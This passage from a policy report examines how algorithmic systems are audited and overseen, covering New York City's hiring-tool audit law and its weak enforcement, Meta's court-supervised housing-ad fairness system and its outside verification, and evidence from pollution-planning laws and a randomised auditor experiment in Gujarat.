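Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much people whose group is unknown could affect the published impact ratio. Suppose a group has 100 known applicants, of whom the tool selected 40. The most selected group has a rate of 0.5, so the published impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. That ratio leaves out another 50 people the tool assessed, because their group is unknown.

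The lowest possible ratio assumes that all 50 belong to this group and that the tool rejected them all:

*40 / (100 + 50) = 0.27, and 0.27 / 0.5 = 0.53*

The highest assumes that all 50 belong to the group and that the tool selected them all:

*(40 + 50) / (100 + 50) = 0.60, and 0.60 / 0.5 = 1.2*

If the other group's rate stays at 0.5, the true ratio could therefore lie anywhere between 0.53 and 1.2. A ratio of 0.53 would fall far short of the four-fifths rule, while 1.2 would mean the tool favours the group that seemed disadvantaged.

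Using this method, the researchers found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both figures show that a published ratio above 0.8 may mean very little, but neither is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

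Auditors could narrow the range without learning anyone's race or sex, because they can usually see whether the tool selected the people with missing data. If it selected 22 of the 50 and rejected 28, the ratio is lowest when only the 28 rejected applicants belong to the group, which gives 40/128 = 0.31 and a ratio of 0.63. It is highest when only the 22 selected applicants do, which gives 62/122 = 0.51 and a ratio of 1.02. The range is still wide, but about 40% narrower. The law does not require auditors to report these results.

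### What state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city agency had looked at audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

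These involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the publication of results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under the law and could gain business from stricter enforcement. They add that the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore covers only companies that had published something, and does not show how many others should have.

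The agency relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but its complaints system worked badly. State auditors made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the agency. Staff told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The agency received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period under review, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), a local news report produced with AI assistance. This low number is poor evidence of compliance because applicants may not know that an employer used a tool, let alone that the tool needed an audit.

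In June 2025 the agency's commissioner told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed. The testimony described an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). A shortage of money does not fully explain the agency's enforcement problems, because DLA Piper reports that it also did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when it decided whether companies had broken the law.

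Wright and colleagues understood the law to give the agency no power to investigate proactively, but state auditors concluded that it could and rarely did. The agency accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. The agency cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It would have had little chance of finding such evidence without looking beyond complaints and published audits.

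### Does it pay to comply?

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses a tool without a valid audit is a separate violation. Suppose an audit costs $20,000, and an employer that skips it would be fined the maximum for each of the 30 days after the first. Ignoring the first day, the fines would total 30 × $1,500 = $45,000. An employer that cared only about these costs would comply if the chance of detection were above $20,000/$45,000, or 44%.

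The result depends heavily on how many days the agency counts and which rate it applies:

| Assumed fine | Total | Chance of detection at which a $20,000 audit breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days at $500 | $15,000 | None, because the audit always costs more |
| 30 days at $1,500 | $45,000 | 44% |
| 365 days at $1,500 | $547,500 | 4% |

The law could therefore deter employers if the agency regularly counted every day of a long violation. But employers probably face less than a 4% chance of detection, because the agency waits for complaints and received two in two years. Failing to notify candidates is a separate violation and could add to the total, although Wright and colleagues found it unclear whether violations are counted by tool, applicant or job posting.

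An unfavourable audit also has a cost beyond the auditor's $20,000 fee. If publishing the results added $30,000 to the employer's expected legal costs, complying would cost $50,000. That is more than the $45,000 fine, so the employer would save money by skipping the audit even if it were certain to be caught. Sharing an audit makes complying cheaper. If 20 employers split the fee, each pays $1,000, and complying is worthwhile at about a 2% chance of detection. This is a good reason to let employers combine their data, as long as the audit also includes separate results for each of them.

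### A larger agency in 2026

Since the state's review, Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the agency's budget and staff, and its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and advises them to list their automated employment decision tools. According to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*, a new research division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, so the agency can evidently handle a large case that depends on company data.

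By late November, there was no public sign of a fine or lawsuit under Local Law 144 in 2026, though the agency may have contacted employers privately. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. But in October the agency also proposed a new rule that would make companies disclose customer-service chatbots and offer customers a person instead, as Sundaram (2026) reported in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*.

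Staff are still limited. Hearing Hearings, an unofficial site that summarises council hearings, reports that the agency had filled 425 of its 484 authorised posts at the time of its preliminary budget hearing. About 40 enforcement lawyers covered all consumer and worker protection in a city of 8.5 million people. They have good reason to put other cases first, because a wage case can recover millions of dollars for workers, while a case under Local Law 144 may produce a modest fine and an audit that nobody has to act on.

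A bill introduced in May 2026 would create a more specialised team within the agency, an office of AI oversight with an online complaint portal. *NYC Council Introduction 919* (intro.nyc, 2026) listed the bill as still in committee. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties, according to Hoodline. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) separately orders a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. The complaint portal would help people who already suspect a violation, but staff would have to look for employers that wrongly treat their tools as exempt.

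### The case for the law and the proposed repairs

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that it produced public data. Gerchick and colleagues could find low ratios, missing applicants and random scores because employers had to publish their audits. They released their dataset and code, so other researchers can check the work or add later audits. Unlike Colorado's 2024 Act, New York's law also specifies what to calculate, which gives other legislators a tested starting point.

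Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor. The law may also mislead people. When enforcement began, some news outlets reported that employers would have to prove their hiring software free of racial and gender bias. An applicant who believed this might trust a tool with a published ratio of 0.6.

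Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws, which address most of the problems they found:

| Problem | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Audits are scattered and employers overwrite them | A public collection kept by the agency, permanent copies and a standard machine-readable format |
| Many applicants have no recorded race or sex | Separate results for these applicants and a range for each impact ratio |
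| Combined data and the median hide what employers do | An explanation of where the data came from, and results at different cut-off scores |
| Audits cover only race and sex | Assessment of other traits, such as disability, age and pregnancy |
| Auditors may see too little of the tool | Greater access to the system |
| Auditors decide for themselves what "passed" means | Published guidelines for reaching a conclusion |
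| Readers cannot tell who is responsible for acting on the results | Disclosure of who reviews them and how the employer makes decisions about bias |
| Employers have little reason to comply | Registration of an audit before use, and visible penalties |

They concede that many of these would be difficult to do. Adding disability, for instance, would probably mean more missing data, because many applicants do not want to tell an employer about a disability. A central collection would be much easier, because employers already have to publish the summaries and would only have to send the agency a copy.

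Registration would not reach employers that consider their tools exempt. The city could reach them by requiring employers to register every tool that scores or ranks candidates and to state the reason for any exemption. Honest employers with minor tools would have more paperwork, but the agency could choose cases from the list and would no longer depend on applicants to discover the tools.

The city would still have to decide what should happen after a bad result. A pass mark of 0.8 would be a mistake, because the example tool would fail because of one applicant in a group of 17. The city could instead require employers to investigate any low ratio and publish an explanation. For a small group, an employer might explain that there are too few applicants to support a conclusion. An employer with thousands of applicants could not give that explanation, and would have to justify the tool, change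 it or stop using it.

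## Meta's housing advertisements: agreed targets, a named reviewer and a court

New York City requires employers to get an audit but doesn't set a standard they must meet. The US Justice Department got Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to accept such a standard by suing it over housing ads in June 2022. Under the settlement, Meta designed its own remedy, but it had to agree numerical targets with the government, let an outside firm check its figures and accept a federal court's supervision until June 2026.

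### How an ad for everyone can miss some people

A landlord who advertises a flat on Facebook chooses an audience and a budget, and Meta decides which people in that audience see the ad. Each time Meta can show someone an ad, it runs an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

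*Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score*

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to click on the ad or take another action the advertiser wants. Meta usually sets the bid too, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose the bid is 1, the quality score is 0.01, and Meta predicts that 3% of women and 2% of men will click. The ad's total value is then 0.04 for women and 0.03 for men. If the best competing ad has a total value of 0.035 for everyone, the landlord's ad wins every auction for women and none for men, even though the landlord targeted both and the predictions differ by only one percentage point. Real auctions have many different competitors, so the result is rarely this extreme, but earlier researchers had found skews by sex and race when they ran pairs of ads with neutral targeting.

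The Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and housing ads. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* describes the case as the federal government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under that Act. The government alleged that Meta encouraged advertisers to include or exclude people by protected traits, and that it offered a tool that relied partly on those traits to find users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It also alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on those traits to decide who in the chosen audience saw a housing ad. The parties settled the same day the government sued, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

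### What Meta agreed to

Meta stopped using the similarity tool, by then called Special Ad Audience, for housing ads. According to Imana and colleagues, outside researchers had found that the tool's audiences were still skewed despite changes Meta made under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance. Meta also agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe or relate to protected traits. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which was trivial for a company of its size but was the most the Fair Housing Act allowed at the time, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc.*

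The expensive part of the settlement was Meta's promise to build the Variance Reduction System, which is meant to make the people who see a housing ad resemble, by sex and race, the people who were eligible to see it. Meta and the US Department of Justice did not agree on targets for the system until January 2023. The settlement ran until June 2026 only because they reached that agreement, as the department explained in a letter to the judge. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) mentions more than a year of collaboration with the department before the launch.

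### How the system works

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) is the company's technical paper on the system, which adjusts the auction while an ad is running:

1. The advertiser labels the ad as a housing ad. Meta also looks for housing ads without the label and refuses to run them.
2. Meta identifies the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. It usually takes a sample of about 6,000 of these people and counts the ads they saw. Each display of an ad is an "impression", and a group's share of these impressions is its *eligible ratio*.
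3. Once the housing ad is running, Meta counts that ad's own impressions. A group's share of them is its *delivery ratio*.
4. Meta compares the two ratios to calculate the variance.
5. A machine-learning module raises or lowers the bid for particular users, so that the ad wins more auctions for groups that have seen too little of it and fewer for groups that have seen too much. The module uses the latest variance and a numerical summary of each user, but not the user's sex or race.
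6. Meta measures the variance again as the ad continues to run, and the module makes further adjustments.

Users report their own sex, but Meta has to estimate race from surname and postcode. The method, called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, gives a probability for each racial or ethnic group, and Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability is above 50%. Someone with a 55% probability of being Hispanic therefore counts fully as Hispanic, although 45% of such people are not. Meta also adds random noise to the counts by race to stop anyone from working out an individual's estimated race.

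The official variance is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios, ignoring plus and minus signs:

*Variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|*

The table applies this to an invented ad for a flat.

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 71% | 11 points |
| Hispanic | 17% | 14% | 3 points |
| African American | 15% | 7% | 8 points |
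| Other | 8% | 8% | 0 points |

The differences add up to 22 points, and the variance is half of that, or 11%. Meta would have to move 11% of the ad's impressions from white users to Hispanic and African American users to match the eligible audience exactly.

The settlement's main threshold is 10%, so this ad narrowly fails. It would pass if Meta moved 1% of the impressions from white to Hispanic users, but African American users would still receive 7% of the impressions instead of 15%. Relative to each group's share of the eligible audience, they would see the ad 0.40 times as often as white users, half of what the four-fifths rule would require in hiring. An ad can also pass while completely excluding a group that makes up less than 10% of the eligible audience.

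### The targets

Meta had to keep most, but not all, of its housing ads within the threshold. From the end of 2023, for housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the variance had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race or ethnicity. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced these figures in January 2023. Meta also had to keep the variance at or below 5% for 84.5% of these ads by sex and 61.0% by estimated race or ethnicity. Slightly lower targets applied to all ads with at least 300 impressions, and ads with fewer impressions did not count.

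Imana and colleagues found two further gaps in these terms. One is that the variance counts impressions rather than people. If men and women are equally eligible, an ad has a variance of zero when 100 men see it once each and one woman sees it 100 times.

The targets also give every ad the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could therefore have met them even if its largest ads failed. To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers used public data on about 33,000 political ads, assuming that housing ads vary in size similarly. The targets allow 19% of ads to miss the 10% threshold for race, and the largest 19% of the political ads received 79% of all impressions. The researchers present no evidence that Meta did this, but the targets did not prevent it, and the outside reviewer could have checked for it.

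### What Guidehouse checked

That reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm. Meta proposed the firm, and the Justice Department had to approve the choice. The government's veto improves on New York's hiring law, but Guidehouse still depended on Meta for its fee.

Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse a compliance report and a dataset listing each housing ad's eligible and actual impressions by group and the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse recalculated the variances and counted how many ads met each threshold. The table shows the results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and the four reports that followed.

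| Period | Within 10% by sex (target) | Within 10% by estimated race (target) |
|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 89.7% (82.6%) | 77.2% (72.2%) |
| May–August 2023 | 94.5% (87.2%) | 81.0% (76.1%) |
| September–December 2023 | 94.8% (91.7%) | 82.3% (81.0%) |
| January–April 2024 | 95.5% (91.7%) | 82.9% (81.0%) |
| May–August 2024 | 95.1% (91.7%) | 85.5% (81.0%) |

Meta met every target in all five periods, and Guidehouse's results never differed from Meta's. But both used the same counts, so if Meta had miscounted the impressions shown to Hispanic users, Guidehouse would have reproduced the mistake.

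Guidehouse could not get data on individual users, so it invented a set of users and ads, had Meta run them through its software and compared the results with its own. This was a useful check because Guidehouse knew the right answers. The test showed that Meta's sampling was unbiased and that Meta's race estimates closely matched Guidehouse's, but it could not show whether Meta's counts for real ads were correct.

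The tests also showed how much the privacy noise could affect the results. In the first report, Meta processed the same invented data 30 times, and the measured variance of one ad ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. On average, the noise made Meta look worse, since 85% of the invented ads met the 10% threshold with noise and 96% without it. Guidehouse later identified two situations where noise could make Meta look better, but concluded that neither affected its finding of compliance.

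Some problems were found only because an outsider was asking questions. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that Meta, while examining the results of one test, found that its software had been drawing samples of the eligible audience that were too small. In late 2023, about one sample in ten had less than three-quarters of the people it should have. Meta fixed the fault in January 2024. In its next report, Guidehouse noted that Meta had left some ads out of the calculation because advertisers had labelled them as both housing and another category, such as credit. Guidehouse estimated the effect of each problem and found that Meta would still have met its targets.

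Meta sometimes met its targets by small margins. In late 2023, it exceeded its four targets for race by between 1.2 and 2.4 percentage points. In a later test on invented data, Guidehouse raised the probability threshold for assigning people to a racial group from 50% to 60%, and some results moved up or down by about two points. A technical choice like this could therefore have decided whether Meta passed. Guidehouse considered the 50% threshold reasonable because it is common practice.

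### An independent experiment

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help by buying ads. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, each for 24 hours with a budget of $20, and labelled one ad in each pair as housing to switch the system on. Meta requires that label on real housing ads, so the researchers advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product instead. They drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which include race and sex, and used equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers chose Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, then inferred viewers' race from their location.

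The system worked as the settlement intended. It reduced the variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 tests, and to below 5% in 15 of them. The variance by sex was already within 5% for most ads without correction.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they used the average delivery ratio of the ads with the system on as their baseline. This is a weakness, because those ads would look close to their own average even if that average were wrong. However, a separate estimate, based on how many voters from each group Meta had matched to accounts, gave a baseline of 43% Black, close to the 42% they had used.

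On average, the system also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of the six tests with the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the ad. Researchers call this "levelling down", because it narrows the gap between groups without benefiting the disadvantaged one.

This cost seems avoidable. The researchers also split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did in the vast majority of tests, and cost less per person. Most landlords could not do this, because they do not know their audience's race and the settlement forbids Meta from letting them target by it. Meta could do it for them using its existing estimates, though dividing the money by race might invite a legal challenge.

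The settlement had no target for reach or cost, so Meta was free to choose a design that met the variance targets at advertisers' expense. The same risk arises whenever a company designs the remedy and others set the target, because the company has little reason to protect anything the target leaves out.

### The same system without a target

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which it had no agreed targets and no reviewer. Imana and colleagues used the hair product to compare the three categories:

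| Label on the ad | Share of impressions shown to Black users |
|---|---|
| None (system off) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Under the housing label, the ad came close to the estimated baseline of 42%. Under the other two labels, it stayed more than 10 points away, closer to the result with no system at all. The company and the basic technology were the same, but only the housing label came with a binding target and outside checks.

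This is some of the most direct evidence available on what is missing when a company defines its own mitigation. But the test was small, covering one product and three audiences, and the researchers could not see how Meta had configured the system for each category. Meta may have had reasons to allow more variation in job and credit ads, but it had not published its targets for them, so advertisers and users could not know that the system would do less for those ads.

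### Could other regulators copy it?

The arrangement does well on the first test of adequacy, because Meta did not set the standard alone. It does fairly well on detecting failures, since Meta had to report every four months whether or not anyone complained. Access to evidence was weaker. The settlement required Meta to give Guidehouse any information it needed to verify compliance, and the court could settle disputes over access, but Guidehouse worked with totals that Meta had prepared. Imana and colleagues suggest that reviewers run their own test ads, which would have let Guidehouse check Meta's counts at little expense.

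The court held the power to stop the system. The settlement was also a court judgment, so the government could have asked the judge to enforce it if Meta had missed its targets. That threat probably mattered more than the $115,054 penalty, which was too small to make Meta rebuild part of its advertising business.

One agreement covered every housing ad on Meta's platforms in the United States, so the government did not have to investigate thousands of landlords. But it bound only Meta. To reach other platforms in the same way, the government would have to investigate and sue each one and spend months negotiating over its technology. A statute could set similar targets for all large platforms and require them to report to a regulator. The statute would need better measures than the settlement's, such as the number of people reached and separate limits for small groups.

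Similar targets would be harder to apply to hiring, where decisions depend on merit. Few people would object if a housing ad reached men and women in proportion to the eligible audience, because merit has no bearing on who should see an ad. Most employers also make far fewer decisions than Meta, so their results would be much noisier. A large vendor of hiring software would suit such an agreement better than an individual employer.

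Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, recommends that platforms ask people which ads for housing, jobs and credit they want to see, instead of predicting what is relevant to them. Someone looking for a flat would then see ads for flats even if similar people rarely click on them. This would address the cause of the skew, whereas Meta's system corrects it afterwards. However, it would depend on users answering.

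### The end of oversight

The settlement's term ended on 27 June 2026. By early December, there was no public sign that the government had sought an extension, or that Meta had said whether it would keep the system running and to what standard.

Little information had been published since well before then. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, listed five reports, the fifth covering the period up to August 2024. No later report appears to be public, so the published results cover slightly less than half of the time for which Meta had agreed targets. As of November 2025, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse showed no court docket entries after January 2023. Neither side had asked the judge to settle a dispute, which could mean that Meta complied without difficulty or that nobody was pressing it.

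Meta must still obey the Fair Housing Act, and switching the system off could expose it to another lawsuit. But the federal government has retreated from disparate-impact enforcement, which makes a new government case less likely, and Meta could make housing ads cheaper for its customers by relaxing the system. Outsiders can at least find out whether it has done so by repeating the 36 paired tests, which would cost $1,440 in ads with the same budgets.

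## Pollution studies: do company plans work, and who should pay the auditor?

The paired advertisements on Facebook showed what one company's system did. To find out whether a type of rule works, researchers need to compare many companies subject to it with similar companies that are not. Most AI laws are too new or too lightly enforced for such studies, but environmental regulation has a longer record. Several American states required factories to write their own plans for reducing toxic chemicals, and researchers in India ran an experiment on who should choose and pay a factory's auditor.

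### Factories that had to write plans

In the 1980s, many residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia. By the end of the decade, an environmental group seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out many toxic chemicals. Industry negotiated with the group to avoid such a law, and in 1989 the legislature unanimously passed the Toxics Use Reduction Act. The Act required factories to analyse their use of toxic chemicals, write plans to reduce it and report on their planning to the state (Coglianese and Nash 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*). A state-authorised planner had to certify that each plan met the Act's criteria. But the Act set no targets for individual factories and did not require them to carry out their plans.

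Fourteen states adopted management-based rules of this kind for toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants that had to plan with those that did not, in a sample of just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under the planning laws made larger cuts in the total pounds of chemicals they released, and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place.

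In *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) estimated that state pollution prevention programmes reduced a plant's average annual releases by 11% to 15%, using data on nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003. These programmes included technical advice, seminars, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for failing to report, so the figure does not measure the effect of planning alone.

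A plan could reduce pollution even if nobody has to carry it out. One explanation is that toxic chemicals cost money, and a factory that studies how it uses a solvent may find it is buying too much. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, carrying out the plan then pays, so the state only has to enforce the planning. Fixing the CV tool probably would not save money this way.

### What reported releases can hide

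Bennear's figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal database to which plants report their own releases. A plant has to report a chemical only if it makes or uses more than a threshold amount. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds, and a plant uses 10,100 pounds and releases 2,000. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds and releases to 1,960, it no longer has to report. The database then shows a fall of 2,000 pounds, although the plant's releases fell by only 40.

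In *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a report on the project that produced Bennear's study, Stavins and Miller estimate that this effect could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. The federal threshold applied in every state, so this does not mean that 40% of Bennear's result is false. The effect would bias her comparison only if plants that had to plan were more likely to drop below the threshold. They might have been, since they knew from their plans how close they were.

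A total in pounds also counts a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen. States chose whether to adopt these laws, and if those that did had stronger environmental movements, their factories might have improved faster even without them.

The main limitation for AI is that all these plants, with or without a planning law, had to publish their releases. Bennear therefore compared planning plus disclosure with disclosure alone. Colorado's 2024 Act would have required plans but not public figures on discrimination, and her study cannot show whether planning works without such disclosure. Bui and Kapon found that filing fees and penalties for failing to report changed releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor, which suggests that outside checks matter even when the company writes the plan.

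Reviews of this research are cautiously positive. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such rules can produce improvements, but that these are probably too small or unreliable for the rules to be society's main approach to environmental protection. In *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, Bennear and Coglianese (2012) ask whether flexible rules should be used more, given that their gains are sometimes small or only potential.

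### An audit market in Gujarat

The evidence on auditors is stronger because it comes from a randomised experiment. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution. On paper, auditors need technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and they may not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. They can also lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

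In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these safeguards had largely failed. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about $800. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as $200. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

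The researchers worked with the state regulator and included all 473 factories in two industrial regions that they found to be subject to the audit rule. They left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
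- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these repeat measurements "backchecks".
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half received $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at some factories under the old system. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows the share of pollution readings within the legal limit.

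| | According to auditors | According to backchecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, which made a factory look compliant but not suspiciously clean. For particulates, an air pollutant, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. They also reported ordinary figures for some very clean factories, presumably because inventing a reading was cheaper than taking one.

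Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed one, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. A law that only sets qualifications for auditors would not have fixed this, because the firms had the skills to report accurately but lacked the incentive.

### Less pollution, but little more compliance

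About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system. Standard deviations put different pollutants on a common scale. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

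The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, probably because an honest audit was a serious threat to extreme polluters but not to factories slightly over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's electricity in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

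The researchers changed all four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and make up the figures. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. If the fee does not cover the work, even a randomly assigned auditor will take shortcuts. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence that it helps, but this was a comparison over time and not a randomised test.

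Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. Two years may also have been too short for factories and auditors to find ways around the system, such as bribing the people who did the backchecks.

### Twice as many inspections

The same four researchers also tested an alternative in Gujarat at the same time: sending more government inspectors. They doubled the inspection rate for a random group of factories and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

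In a 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that the programme more than doubled a factory's chance of an inspection, and also its chance of a citation for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, the factories on which it imposed most of its costly penalties. The average extra inspection cost a factory about half as much as an ordinary one. The programme would therefore have looked successful to a regulator that judged itself by the number of inspections and citations.

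When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. These could receive ten inspections a year, while half of all factories received less than one. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

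These results are consistent with the audit experiment. Random selection helped there but did little here because the two studies used it for different things. Assigning auditors at random stops a factory from choosing a lenient one, whereas picking factories at random for inspection sends inspectors to many places where they find little that the regulator will punish.

The same arithmetic applies to hiring tools. Suppose 50 of 1,000 employers use a seriously biased tool, and a city can inspect 40 employers a year. Random inspections would find two of them on average. If audit results and complaints narrowed the search to 200 employers that included 40 of the 50, the same number of inspections would find eight. New York City has little of this information because it has no register and receives hardly any complaints. Some random inspections would still be useful because they can reveal problems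 that the city's information misses.

### Could the audit reform work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. But they think the conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits, and in all the markets they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. New York's hiring law and the Meta settlement both left this conflict in place, although the government could veto Meta's choice. The table applies each part of the Gujarat reform to a hiring tool.

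| Part of the reform | How it could work for a hiring tool | What is harder than in a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A regulator draws the auditor from an approved list | There may be few qualified auditors, and each needs time to learn the tool |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | Vendors pay into a fund, which pays auditors the same whatever they find | Tools differ more in the work they need, so the fee would have to vary by type |
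| Backchecks | A second auditor repeats some audits using the original records | Missing data on race or sex is still missing the second time |
| Pay for accuracy | Auditors earn a bonus for correct counts and for finding known faults | There is no agreed correct answer to whether a gap is justified |

The payment method is probably the easiest part to copy, since it does not depend on what the auditor measures. But the experiment did not test a levy on companies, because the researchers raised the money themselves. Random assignment is harder for specialised work. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, while METR's assessment of Anthropic took about eleven weeks and required staff who already understood AI research. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years where learning about a client is expensive. That would still prevent a company from dismissing an auditor who displeased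 it.

Backchecks depend on having something definite to measure, such as whether a factory's particulate reading is above 150 milligrams per cubic metre. For a hiring tool, a second auditor can check how many women applied and how many the tool selected. That check would have exposed the New York audit that used random scores. But two honest auditors may disagree about which jobs to combine, which cut-off score to use or whether the work justifies a gap. Paying them for agreement on such questions would reward them for guessing the checker's opinion, so the bonus should cover only facts that a checker can establish.

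Regulators could also check auditors with cases where the answer is already known. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which a supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could lower some women's scores in a set of applications and give the set to auditors, much as Braithwaite's quality manager slipped weak samples into the laboratory. This would test whether auditors can find a fault and are willing to report it, even where nobody agrees how large a gap is acceptable.

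An audit goes out of date when the software changes, but a backcheck is still possible if the vendor keeps a copy of each version of its tool, along with the applications and scores. A checker can then repeat the original test exactly, whereas a factory's smoke is gone by the time a second inspector arrives. The law would have to require vendors to keep these records and to get a new audit after any change that substantially affects the scores, because otherwise a vendor could pass the audit with one version and sell another.

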